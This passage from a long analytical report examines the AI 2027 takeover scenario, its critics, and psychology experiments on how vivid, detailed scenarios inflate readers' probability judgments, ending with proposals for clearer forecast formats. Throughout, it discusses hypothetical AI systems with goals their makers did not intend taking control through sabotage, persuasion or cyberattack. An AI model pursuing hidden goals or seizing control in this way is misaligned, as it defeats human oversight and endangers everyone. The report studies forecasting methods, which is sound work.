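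The routes in *AI 2027* share at least one disputed premise, that automating coding greatly speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* forecasts that a superhuman coder will make progress about five times as fast. The Inference reviewer expects between 1.2 and 3 times, because companies are short of computing power for experiments and extra coders can't supply it. If the reviewer is right, every route that relies on a very fast takeoff becomes less likely at once, regardless of who steals which model or how the committee votes. The forecasters' November 2026 estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up makes the bottom of the reviewer's range look too low. The five-fold figure is still a forecast, though, and slower routes to takeover don't depend on it.

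The defence also applies only to the outcome, not the date. A story in which takeover happens in 2045 adds to the overall chance of takeover, but not to the chance of one by 2030. An author who answers doubts about 2027 by pointing to the many routes to takeover has switched from a claim about when it happens to a claim about whether it happens.

### Errors in the other direction

Marcus thinks overconfidence does harm. If people believe AGI is imminent, he argues, AI companies can raise more money, and governments will favor short-term measures such as export controls over long-term research on safer designs. Underestimating progress can also do harm, because people who expect little have no reason to prepare. Todd compared forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress.

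A vague forecast is harder to check than a detailed one, though it may sound more modest. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have written only that a superintelligent AI would find some way to win, but they say this would have lost much of the project's value. The detail also let Marcus multiply the probabilities of eight steps and Harms ask why Agent-4 stays in its datacenter.

Detail can also raise a reader's estimate for good reasons, as the invasion of Poland may have done for the forecasters in Istanbul. Hastings, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, gave the example of two statements about a 180-digit number. The first is that the number has a factor beginning with the digit 2, which would take years of computer time to confirm from scratch. The second gives the factor, and anyone with a computer can check it in seconds. Someone who reads both has good reason to be more confident of the first.

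This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because anyone who has checked the factor should raise their estimate of the first statement too. It helps to sort the details in a scenario by whether they can be checked. The technical figures for the theft of Agent-2 are a little like the factor, since an engineer can check them, but nobody can check the predicted month until it comes.

Listing alternatives may also make writers less convincing. One commenter under the essay suggested that the more often "or" appears in an explanation, the more listeners think the speaker is guessing, even though each "or" makes the claim more likely to be true. If so, writers who describe five ways AI could take over may seem less sure of their subject than writers who describe one, and readers would trust them less even though they were more careful.

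Critics also disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants a probability for every unlikely step. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?* and came to distrust such figures, which they think carry an "aura of perceived objectivity". They would rather see more about chips, money, institutions and politics. *AI 2027* covers all four in detail, which makes it more realistic by their standard but less probable as a complete story. Their review did not study scenario narratives or test how readers react to numbers, but titotal's findings show that their worry can apply to *AI 2027*, whose graphs looked more rigorous than the model behind them.

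### Which versions of the charge hold

| Version of the charge | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The authors give no probability for the story or its endings | Yes |
| The timelines model and its graphs looked more rigorous than they were | Yes, though the authors have corrected some of the faults |
| The story is too smooth, which makes its date early | Yes, and Lifland largely agrees |
| The authors describe no alternatives and admit no doubt | No, as the endings and notes show |
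| The authors all expected superhuman AI in 2027 | No, although the title encourages the mistake |
| The story is improbable, so a takeover is too | No, unless every route needs an improbable premise |
| Readers come away overconfident despite the caveats | Depends on evidence about readers |
| Probabilities and graphs make speculation seem objective | Depends on evidence about readers |

When a title or a hidden note predictably leads many careless readers to the same mistake, the author shares the blame, because the author could have prevented it. Only tests on readers can show how many people make these mistakes and whether a clearer warning would stop them.

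## Experiments on how people judge detailed scenarios

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied versions of the question of whether scenarios leave readers too confident. Their participants mostly judged elections, ball games or medical cases after a task that took a few minutes. AI scenarios are much longer and describe unprecedented events, so readers have little experience to check them against. Most readers also chose to read them, whereas researchers usually assign participants a text. A few recent experiments used texts about AI, but none used *AI 2027* or any other full-length scenario narrative.

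### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but did not change how many games they predicted the team would win. Some participants also had to explain the imagined result, which made no further difference.

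Carroll interpreted the results to mean that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine. If so, a vivid story about an AI takeover should raise readers' estimates of its likelihood even if the story contains no new evidence. But Carroll compared people who had imagined opposite results, so a gap between the groups does not show which one had moved away from a sensible estimate, or by how much.

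Explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to people who know it is hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and then explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory about human behavior remained more confident in it a week later.

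Warning people about a bias does not always reduce it. In one experiment that Hirt and Markman cite, telling participants about a possible bias and asking them to be unbiased did not help, but asking them to consider the opposite conclusion did. In another, participants avoided a related bias when they expected to justify their judgments to other people and have those judgments compared with experts' judgments. A disclaimer such as "one of many possible futures" is closer to the warning that failed, because it reminds readers that there are other futures without describing any.

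In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind and proposed that people who imagine or explain something temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. In his account, this assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, and it leads them to neglect alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to increase their confidence in it. Reading a scenario narrative is arguably such a task, since each chapter makes sense only if the reader accepts the one before.

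The participants in these studies did the imagining and explaining themselves, however, so they were more like people writing a scenario than people reading one. Scenario writers may therefore be at greater risk than readers. The published forecasts of the *AI 2027* team show no clear sign of this. While the team was writing, Lifland's median date for AGI moved earlier, but Kokotajlo's moved later. New evidence also arrived during those months, so neither change can be attributed to writing alone.

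### Listing the ways something could happen

An author can also make an outcome seem more likely by listing different ways to reach it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). Their theory is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In its basic form,

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

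where s(A) is the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Replacing a general description with a list of the possibilities it covers, which they call unpacking, usually increases its support.

Suppose a reader gives "AI takes control" a support of 2 and "AI does not take control" a support of 8. The reader will judge a takeover 2/10 = 20% likely. Unpacking the takeover into sabotage, persuasion and cyberattack, each with a support of 1, raises its total to 3 and its judged probability to 3/11 ≈ 27%. If the other side is instead unpacked into chip shortages, new laws and successful safety research, and its support rises from 8 to 12, the judged probability of a takeover falls to 2/14 ≈ 14%. The evidence is the same in all three cases. A scenario that describes one takeover in detail and only briefly remarks that things could go differently unpacks just the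 takeover side.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital physicians. They told the physicians about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the physicians divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis and two other diagnoses. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

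This is a problem for scenarios with two endings. Their readers face a choice between a race, a slowdown and "anything else", which resembles the short list in the experiment. The experiment suggests that they will assign too little probability to "anything else".

In a second test, Redelmeier and colleagues dropped the requirement that the estimates add up to 100%. Each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack and estimated the chance of one outcome, knowing that colleagues were estimating others.

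| Outcome for the patient | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the correct total is 100%. All four groups also overestimated their outcome compared with the frequencies in the medical literature.

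Support theory accounts for such totals. Suppose each of four outcomes has a support of 1 when named, but the other three together have only 1.5 when people think of them as "anything else". Each outcome then gets 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%, and the four add up to 160%. The theory also predicts that the excess will disappear when there are only two possibilities, because neither is then a catch-all for several others. When 149 medical students judged the same patient's chance either of surviving the hospital stay or of dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that even two complementary probabilities can add up to more or less than 100%.

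A reader who judges each of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings separately would therefore probably assign them probabilities that add up to far more than 100%. The same reader might give a more coherent answer to a single question about whether AI will take control by 2040.

The effect can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32% did, although both versions said that many diagnoses were possible. Similarly, a few named futures may influence a policymaker more than a general statement that many are possible.

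Political experts make the same mistake about the future. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios, including several for the future of Canada. As they did so, the probabilities they assigned rose until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over one. Experts who drew on many ideas were more susceptible than those who relied on one big theory, although the first group usually forecast better. Open-minded readers who take every branch of a scenario seriously may also overestimate the probabilities.

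Some of these higher estimates may have corrected an oversight, as may have happened with the forecasters in Istanbul. For example, physicians given the short list may have forgotten appendicitis. The total of 164% is clearer evidence of error, because no facts about the patient could justify it.

### Explaining an alternative

The effect of explaining one outcome can disappear if people go on to explain another. Hirt and Markman ran three experiments on this, of which the third is the most informative about alternative endings. In May and June 1993 they recruited 115 baseball fans, who read scouting reports on the seven teams in a National League division. Some then wrote down how the Montreal Expos might have come to win the division. Others did this and then explained a win by a different team. All estimated the Expos' chance of winning it and rated their confidence in their predictions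 about the team.

| What the fans explained | Average chance of an Expos win | Confidence (0 to 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 8.1 |
| A win by the Expos | 69% | 9.5 |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% | 7.8 |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% | 8.0 |
| The Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% | 7.5 |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% | 9.2 |

Writing one explanation raised the estimate of the Expos' chances by 23 percentage points. A second explanation removed nearly all of that increase, unless it was about the Marlins, a brand-new team that fans thought had almost no chance. Considering an implausible alternative left people about as sure of the Expos as considering none.

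The second explanation also reminded fans of a more plausible alternative than the one they explained. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank that team significantly higher than other fans did, but they moved the Philadelphia Phillies up from about third place to second. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

The alternative doesn't have to be the opposite of the original outcome. In their first experiment, Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about two firefighters that showed no link between taking risks and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better estimated a correlation of 0.65, those who explained why they might do worse estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. Students who explained any two of the three possible relationships (positive, negative or none) gave estimates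 between 0.26 and 0.33, close to those of the students who explained nothing.

In Hirt and Markman's second experiment, 548 students read about an upcoming game between two fictional football teams. Explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win *by the same team* also removed the bias. Students who did this still remembered more facts in that team's favor, so the bias did not disappear because they remembered the facts more evenly. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation makes people realize the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, and that they then consider further possibilities.

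This is encouraging for scenarios whose endings share a storyline, since the second ending need not contradict everything in the first. But the Marlins result suggests that a second ending may moderate confidence only in readers who find it plausible. Max Harms, for example, considers the race ending of *AI 2027* its only realistic path. For a reader who agrees, the slowdown ending would be like a win by the Marlins and would probably leave belief in the race ending intact.

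Removing the effect of an explanation can still leave an inaccurate estimate. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos 46%, although on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they had given the Phillies 46% as well, only 8% would have remained for the other five teams, four of which they thought had a fair chance. The 46% for the Expos was probably too high because the researchers had asked about one named team against an unnamed rest, which Tversky and Koehler's theory suggests raises the estimate for the named team.

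Giving people several scenarios can also make their forecasts worse. In 2019 Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal reported that providing an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could harm people's forecasts of product demand. Their participants received the scenarios ready-made, as readers of *AI 2027* do, whereas Hirt and Markman's participants wrote their own explanations. The benefit may depend on working out what would make an outcome happen, which a reader of the second ending of *AI 2027* does not have to do.

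### Counts, percentages and words of doubt

Stating chances as frequencies may help too. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey, people made fewer errors when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. According to *Support Theory*, unpacking an event into separate possibilities also raises its total judged chance by less when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities.

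Psychologists have disagreed about how much asking for frequencies corrects the conjunction fallacy. In 1999 Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many people who seem to commit the fallacy are answering a different question. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and "feminist bank teller" is a more believable description of Linda than "bank teller". "How many" doesn't have this second meaning, and the fallacy largely disappeared in their experiments when they asked for frequencies.

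Daniel Kahneman disagreed, so he and Hertwig designed a set of experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter and published the results in 2001. Frequencies alone did not eliminate the error. It disappeared when the researchers also used Hertwig's clearer wordings, such as "bank tellers who are feminists", and removed the unrelated statements that had separated the two critical ones. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently, but the experiments make it hard to argue that frequencies are a complete remedy, since people also needed to see clearly that one group was part of the other.

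An AI scenario rarely makes that visible. Saying that something happens in 7 of 100 futures resembles the question about 100 men, but nobody can survey 100 futures, so the figure still comes from an author's judgment. Linda's description is only a few sentences long and its two options appear side by side, so it is unknown whether counts would help someone who reads only the detailed story.

The argument about the word "probable" also applies to the word "plausible" in *AI 2027*'s footnotes. A reader who takes it to mean believable may agree with the footnotes without having any probability in mind.

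The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%. In tests across 24 countries, published in 2014 by David Budescu and colleagues, people's interpretations of the panel's phrases varied and were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the phrase, interpretations moved closer to the official meaning. *AI 2027* gives no definitions of its terms.

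Lifland didn't want a prominent disclaimer because he thought outsiders might dismiss the forecast as useless. Experiments on trust suggest that a disclaimer would do little harm. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. These were statements about the present, for which a range such as plus or minus 5% looks like good practice. Readers might react differently to a forecast whose range runs from 2027 to after 2050.

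### Experiments with texts about AI

The closest test of a vivid AI scenario used experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, most of them academic researchers in machine learning. Each read one of four short texts, which Field assigned at random:

- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future
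- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a *WIRED* article on the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, as a baseline

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field found no significant difference between the texts, and Aschenbrenner's scenario was no more persuasive than the magazine article. One respondent dismissed the assigned text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that vividness can also put experts off.

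Only 87 of the experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. The experiment could have detected a large effect of vivid detail but would easily have missed a moderate one. It also measured agreement with general statements, so an expert whose estimate of the chance of a takeover rose from 2% to 4% might have given the same answers both times.

Members of the public changed their views more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 American readers excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if readers' views had shifted than if they had not.

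Their predictions changed much less. The results favored little or no change in whether readers expected AI to replace human workers. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question most relevant to takeover stories. Hou and colleagues used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. Still, readers clearly became gloomier about AI, while it is unclear whether they became surer of what it would do. Researchers who ask only whether a scenario worried people could mistake greater gloom for greater certainty.

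The main part of the same experiment tested wording. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used humanlike language, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the others described the same facts in mechanical terms. The wording had little or no effect on most opinions. This suggests that readers' opinions of a scenario depend more on what Agent-4 does than on whether it is described with words like "wants". But these articles had no plot, and readers might respond differently to an AI that is a character in a story.

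Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35, and then took audience questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

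Those who knew least about the subject moved the most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about them before.) The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the others. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans showed the same pattern, with those who knew the game best less affected by explaining an Expos win. If this pattern also holds for scenarios, the specialists who comment on a draft are poor guides to how strongly it will affect the public.

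The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers' confidence increased the most. This is the closest there is to direct evidence for the claim that such material makes people overconfident, but it has two interpretations. Kestin and Soares think the listeners had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. On Koehler's account, spending an hour treating a hypothesis as true would raise confidence whether or not the arguments were good. The survey can't show which happened, because nobody knows the correct probability.

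The event also had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was unusual, with a median estimate of about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Readers who seek out a takeover scenario may be equally unusual. Many will already be convinced, so the average effect on them could be smaller than on people who open it after seeing a headline.

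UC Merced describes a survey experiment from March 2024 in which people read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions. Different groups read that this would happen in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group read no date. People given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late ones. Dates may therefore have less influence than the criticism of *AI 2027*'s title suggests. However, critics of the title worried mostly that people would believe the authors expected AGI in 2027, and a reader could believe that without being alarmed by it.

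A story can also change what people expect about events it doesn't describe. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an experiment with 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. The imagined crisis may have raised those estimates, as the title cautiously suggests, but with about 21 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a frightening scenario could make readers think a disaster more likely and also expect governments to act against it. A researcher who asked only about the disaster would miss the change in what readers expect from governments.

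## Proposals for vivid scenarios that do not seem more likely than they are

The experiments suggest that people judge a possible future better when they can see how its steps combine and what could happen instead. Scenario writers and their critics have tried or proposed several ways to show this while keeping the story. A few more follow from the experiments, though no takeover scenario seems to use them.

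### A chain of steps with a visible total

Gary Marcus wanted a probability for every unlikely step in *AI 2027*. Putting such numbers in the story itself would soon spoil it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) notes how awkward it is to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Authors could instead print a short list of the main steps beside the story, with a conditional probability for each and the product of them all. This would help readers who find each step plausible but don't multiply the probabilities. The proposal is an inference from the conjunction rule and the experiments, since none of the scenarios described so far includes such a list.

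Suppose a takeover story has four main steps. Its author could state their combined probability in one sentence: "There is about a 7% chance that AI automates coding by the end of 2029, becomes superintelligent within two years, has goals its makers did not intend, and takes control." That is short, but a table giving the probability of each step would show readers where the 7% comes from.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far | Futures left out of 100 |
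|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding by the end of 2029 | 0.4 | 40% | 40 |
| Superintelligence follows within two years | 0.5 | 20% | 20 |
| It has goals its makers did not intend | 0.6 | 12% | 12 |
| It takes control | 0.6 | 7.2% | 7 |

A scenario could also describe what happens in the other futures. In 60 out of 100 futures, AI doesn't automate coding in time. In 20 more, it automates coding, but superintelligence takes longer than two years or never comes. In 8, superintelligence arrives with the goals its makers intended, and in about 5 it has other goals but people stay in control. The whole story comes true in the remaining 7. Presenting probabilities as counts reduced errors in some of the experiments. This count also names the alternatives, which people tend to underrate when they are grouped together as "anything else".

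Readers can then put in their own numbers. Someone who gives the first step a 10% chance and keeps the given numbers for the other three gets a total of about 2%. Someone who gives the four steps 80%, 70%, 80% and 80% gets 36%. These totals differ by a factor of 20, but would differ by only 2.5 if the two readers agreed about the first step. Most of their disagreement is therefore about when AI will automate coding, so they would learn more from arguing about that than about whether AI would seize power.

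Authors should also state the probability of an AI takeover by any route. If AI takes control in a tenth of the other 93 of 100 futures, that probability is about 16%. Small errors compound over a long chain of steps. An author who sets every conditional probability 10% below its correct value will understate the probability of a four-step chain by about a third, and of a 12-step chain by about 70%.

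The main difficulty is that co-authors would have to agree on the numbers or show that they disagree. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are far apart on whether a race would end in a takeover. A joint figure for that step would hide their main disagreement, so each would need his own column.

### Several stories from one forecast

Authors can also write more than one story from the same forecast to show the range it allows. In August 2026 Lifland said on AXRP that his median for takeoff, the time from automated coding to superintelligence, was two years, and his 80th percentile about ten. If a takeoff five times faster than his median is as likely as one five times slower, his 20th percentile is about five months. A fast, a middle and a slow story would then have takeoffs of five months, two years and ten years. Governments might not have time to pass a law in the first, while the last would include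 at least two American presidential elections. Readers of all three would be less likely to mistake any one story's pace for the forecast.

Romeo Dean (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did something similar on a small scale in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. Dean spent three Sundays on the scenario, in which AI automates coding in 2032 and the story then splits into a fast and a slow takeoff. In the fast branch, superintelligence arrives within months and an American company loses control of it. In the slow branch, China builds superintelligence first, in 2035, and keeps control of it. Dean suggests that other writers fork their scenarios at the 30th and 70th percentiles of their own forecasts. This shows readers two quite different worlds, but still leaves a 60% chance that takeoff is faster than the fast branch or slower than the slow one.

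Changing one variable in a scenario also changes others, and readers can misunderstand the result. They might conclude that Dean trusts China more than America to control AI, which he denies under the heading "Major disclaimer". He thinks a fast takeoff would favor the United States, which starts with more computing power, but it would leave little time to make AI safe. A slow one would give China time to catch up and everyone more time for safety research.

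Fast, middle and slow versions can still leave out wars and crashes. Sampling events at random, which Lifland thinks his team perhaps should have done more of, would bring some in. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave suitable numbers when they replied to a writer called Yitzi. In Yitzi's alternative timeline, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests together delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The *AI 2027* team's reply supposed a 30% chance for each shock. If the three are independent, 100 random draws would on average give

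- no shocks in 34 stories
- one shock in 44
- two shocks in 19
- all three in 3.

*AI 2027* resembles the 34 and Yitzi's timeline the 3, while the most common kind of story, with a single shock, is one that neither told. (The shocks are probably not independent. A war over Taiwan would make a crash much more likely, so all three would occur together more often than this.)

Random draws protect readers only if the author decides on the number of stories in advance and publishes all of them. Otherwise the author can keep drawing until they get a convenient future. If critics single out one strange event, the author could show them the list of events and their probabilities.

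The AI Futures Project already has something like a sample of scenarios from its four-hour role-playing exercise, which it has run more than 30 times with 8 to 14 people each time. Every run included cyberattacks, and in some China invaded Taiwan. A table of how each run ended would show how much the outcomes varied, but it would not give probabilities, because the results depend on who played and how they imagined their roles.

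Writing several long stories takes a lot of work, but Dean needed only three days, and the AI Futures Project says a one-page scenario is better than nothing. An author could therefore publish one long story with several one-page alternatives. It is unclear how well this would work, because at least one experiment found that ready-made scenarios made people's forecasts worse.

### Rival stories

Scenarios based on the same forecast share its mistakes. If automating coding speeds up research much less than forecast, the fast, middle and slow scenarios will all be too fast. Only someone who disagrees with the forecast is likely to write a scenario with the smaller speedup.

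This was one purpose of the $2,500 prize for alternatives to *AI 2027*. The response was small for a scenario that, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the scenarios people submitted "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped", and he was disappointed that so few people had built on the work. A good alternative can take months to write, so $2,500 may be too little to pay for one, and people who doubt that anyone can predict AI in such detail have little reason to try.

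The critic titotal wrote a rival story about AI that ruins the world without becoming smarter than people. In it, a company replaces architects with a chatbot that designs cheap, miserable apartments. Other businesses dismiss their own experts, and standards fall until an AI warning system mistakes a group of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. Before the story, titotal says that it is not a forecast and probably won't happen. Two sections follow the story, one giving sources on the real trends behind it and the other discussing how likely it is.

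That last section goes beyond a disclaimer by giving reasons on both sides. titotal expects that a backlash would stop such a decline long before the end, because most people dislike technology companies. But the story needs much less capable AI than a takeover does, and it could happen even if AI had exactly the goals its makers intended. The section also warns that a story invites readers to suspend disbelief, which is the wrong state of mind for judging a forecast, and that it has to present one outcome as what happened. The drawback is that these last pages weaken the effect of the rest of the story. titotal also gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 1% or one in a million. The story assumes that progress in AI mostly stalls, which already looks wrong.

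Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, called for many more rivals the day after *AI 2040* came out. He wants a large set of competing scenarios, some predicting and some recommending. Other plans for AI exist, he says, but their authors keep them abstract enough to fit many futures, so nobody can see where they break down. His list of plans to write out includes

- a halt of at least a few years, with different conditions for ending it
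- American regulation first, and a deal with China later if it is still necessary
- limits on each country's stock of AI chips, like those in arms control treaties
- a single international project to build the most advanced AI, with everyone else well behind.

Several of these scenarios would compete directly with Plan A, so a reader could compare stories written in similar detail. Larsen also wants scenarios for plans he thinks are worse but easier to adopt.

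The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, has published two scenarios of this kind under the name *AI Pathways*. In one, companies build powerful tools that don't act on their own. In the other, many independent groups develop technology, with an emphasis on defense. Both describe ideas that people often mention but rarely work out in detail.

Even in a large collection, the share of stories that end badly would not be the probability of a bad outcome. The collection would be more informative if every author gave a probability for each story's outcome, including their own. This is again an inference, not an existing practice. If ten authors each gave their own story 30% and the others 2%, readers would learn that the authors disagreed and that at most a few of them could be right.

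### Stories that test a plan

In the AI Futures Project's "scenario scrutiny", a writer tests a policy by writing a story about it, so the story's own probability matters less. The writer starts from the present, assumes the policy is adopted, and keeps asking what happens next. At each point the writer also asks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. If a government in the story could gain by cheating and doesn't, the writer has to explain why or let it cheat.

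This can reveal weaknesses in a proposal. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find they have no idea what it would involve. Someone who proposes retraining people who lose their jobs has to say which jobs AI won't also take. Plans to beat China to AGI often don't say what happens after the victory, and the writer Gwern asks what America would do with its year's lead. Liability laws may discourage some risky products, but they don't help OpenBrain when it must choose between using a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing its lead.

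The *AI 2040* team caught one of its own mistakes this way. While writing the scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realized that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story, which also changed what they recommend governments do now. A list of principles would probably not have exposed the problem, because "agree to pause" and "verify the agreement" sound fine side by side.

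Outsiders can ask the same question. Plan A's last resort is to destroy the other country's AI computing power. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks "What do we do before then?" and finds no adequate procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. This gap would have been hard to find from an outline of the plan alone.

The equilibrium test has a weakness too. A commenter on the project's post argued that governments often follow a leader's ego rather than their interests. If Xi insulted Trump on television, American policy might change even though neither country's incentives had changed much. The project grants that people don't always act in their own interest, and asks writers to explain why when someone in a scenario doesn't.

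A more serious risk is that the writer favors the plan. The same person usually chooses the policy, the obstacles and everyone's reactions. Séb Krier, a policy researcher who once worked for the UK government, objected to Plan A partly because it is "not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours a particular outcome". He added that detail can create a false sense of coherence. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that it is very difficult, because favored ideas kept conflicting with other parts of the story. It does express regret at not separating description from recommendation more clearly.

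Both sides have a point. Consistency rules out many stories, but a determined writer may still find one in which a bad plan works. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose 30% of plans are good, and that a plan's supporters can write a convincing success story for 95% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones. If they succeed, the chance that the plan is good rises only from 30% to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 40%.

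If they fail, it drops to about 5%. The project draws a similar conclusion without numbers. It calls failure "a big red flag" and compares success to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but is not enough to win the contract.

A plan's success in a story would be stronger evidence that the plan is good if opponents controlled the rest of the story's world. If 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones survived the opponents' attempts to break them, survival would raise the chance that a plan is good from 30% to 63%. Role-playing exercises work partly like this, because the person playing China has no duty to make an American plan succeed. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, uses another way to separate writing the plan from writing the world around it. It describes five futures that assume no action by the UK government, so that officials can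 test different policies against them. Because the futures leave those policies out, they could not have been shaped to make one succeed. The report also says that the scenarios overlap and that the real future will contain parts of each, so nobody should divide a 100% probability among the five.

The AI Futures Project names two risks to scenario writers. They may grow more confident while still confused about points they skipped, and they may fixate on the future they wrote about, which it calls perhaps the biggest risk of all. It recommends using outside reviewers and choosing policies that would also work in other plausible futures. For small policies, it suggests asking how much the writers had to change the future they expected before the policy made a difference.

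### Titles, opening screens and doubts in the text

The easiest change is to leave the year out of the title, so that readers don't assume the authors expect the events to happen that year. The story can still include dates, which make it testable.

Kokotajlo said his team chose the name *AI 2027* with the help of a survey. His own first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better, and even its proposed web address included 2027. One reader objected that this title would have been inaccurate, because the scenario spends only about seven paragraphs on superintelligence. Another doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention. That potential loss of attention is the main drawback of a different title, and it is hard to estimate. Changing the title after publication is harder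 than choosing a different one at the start. Kokotajlo thought renaming the scenario would mean giving up a lot to repeat something his team had said from the beginning, though he allowed that they might have to do it.

A further inference is that authors should state the story's overall probability on the first screen. For the invented chain above, the statement could be: "We think there is about a 7% chance of events like these, and about a 16% chance of an AI takeover by any route." Readers could then no longer take "our best guess" to mean "probably". The same sentence would fit in a link preview. Some readers might stop at 7%, but others might read on because they consider a 16% chance of losing control of the world serious.

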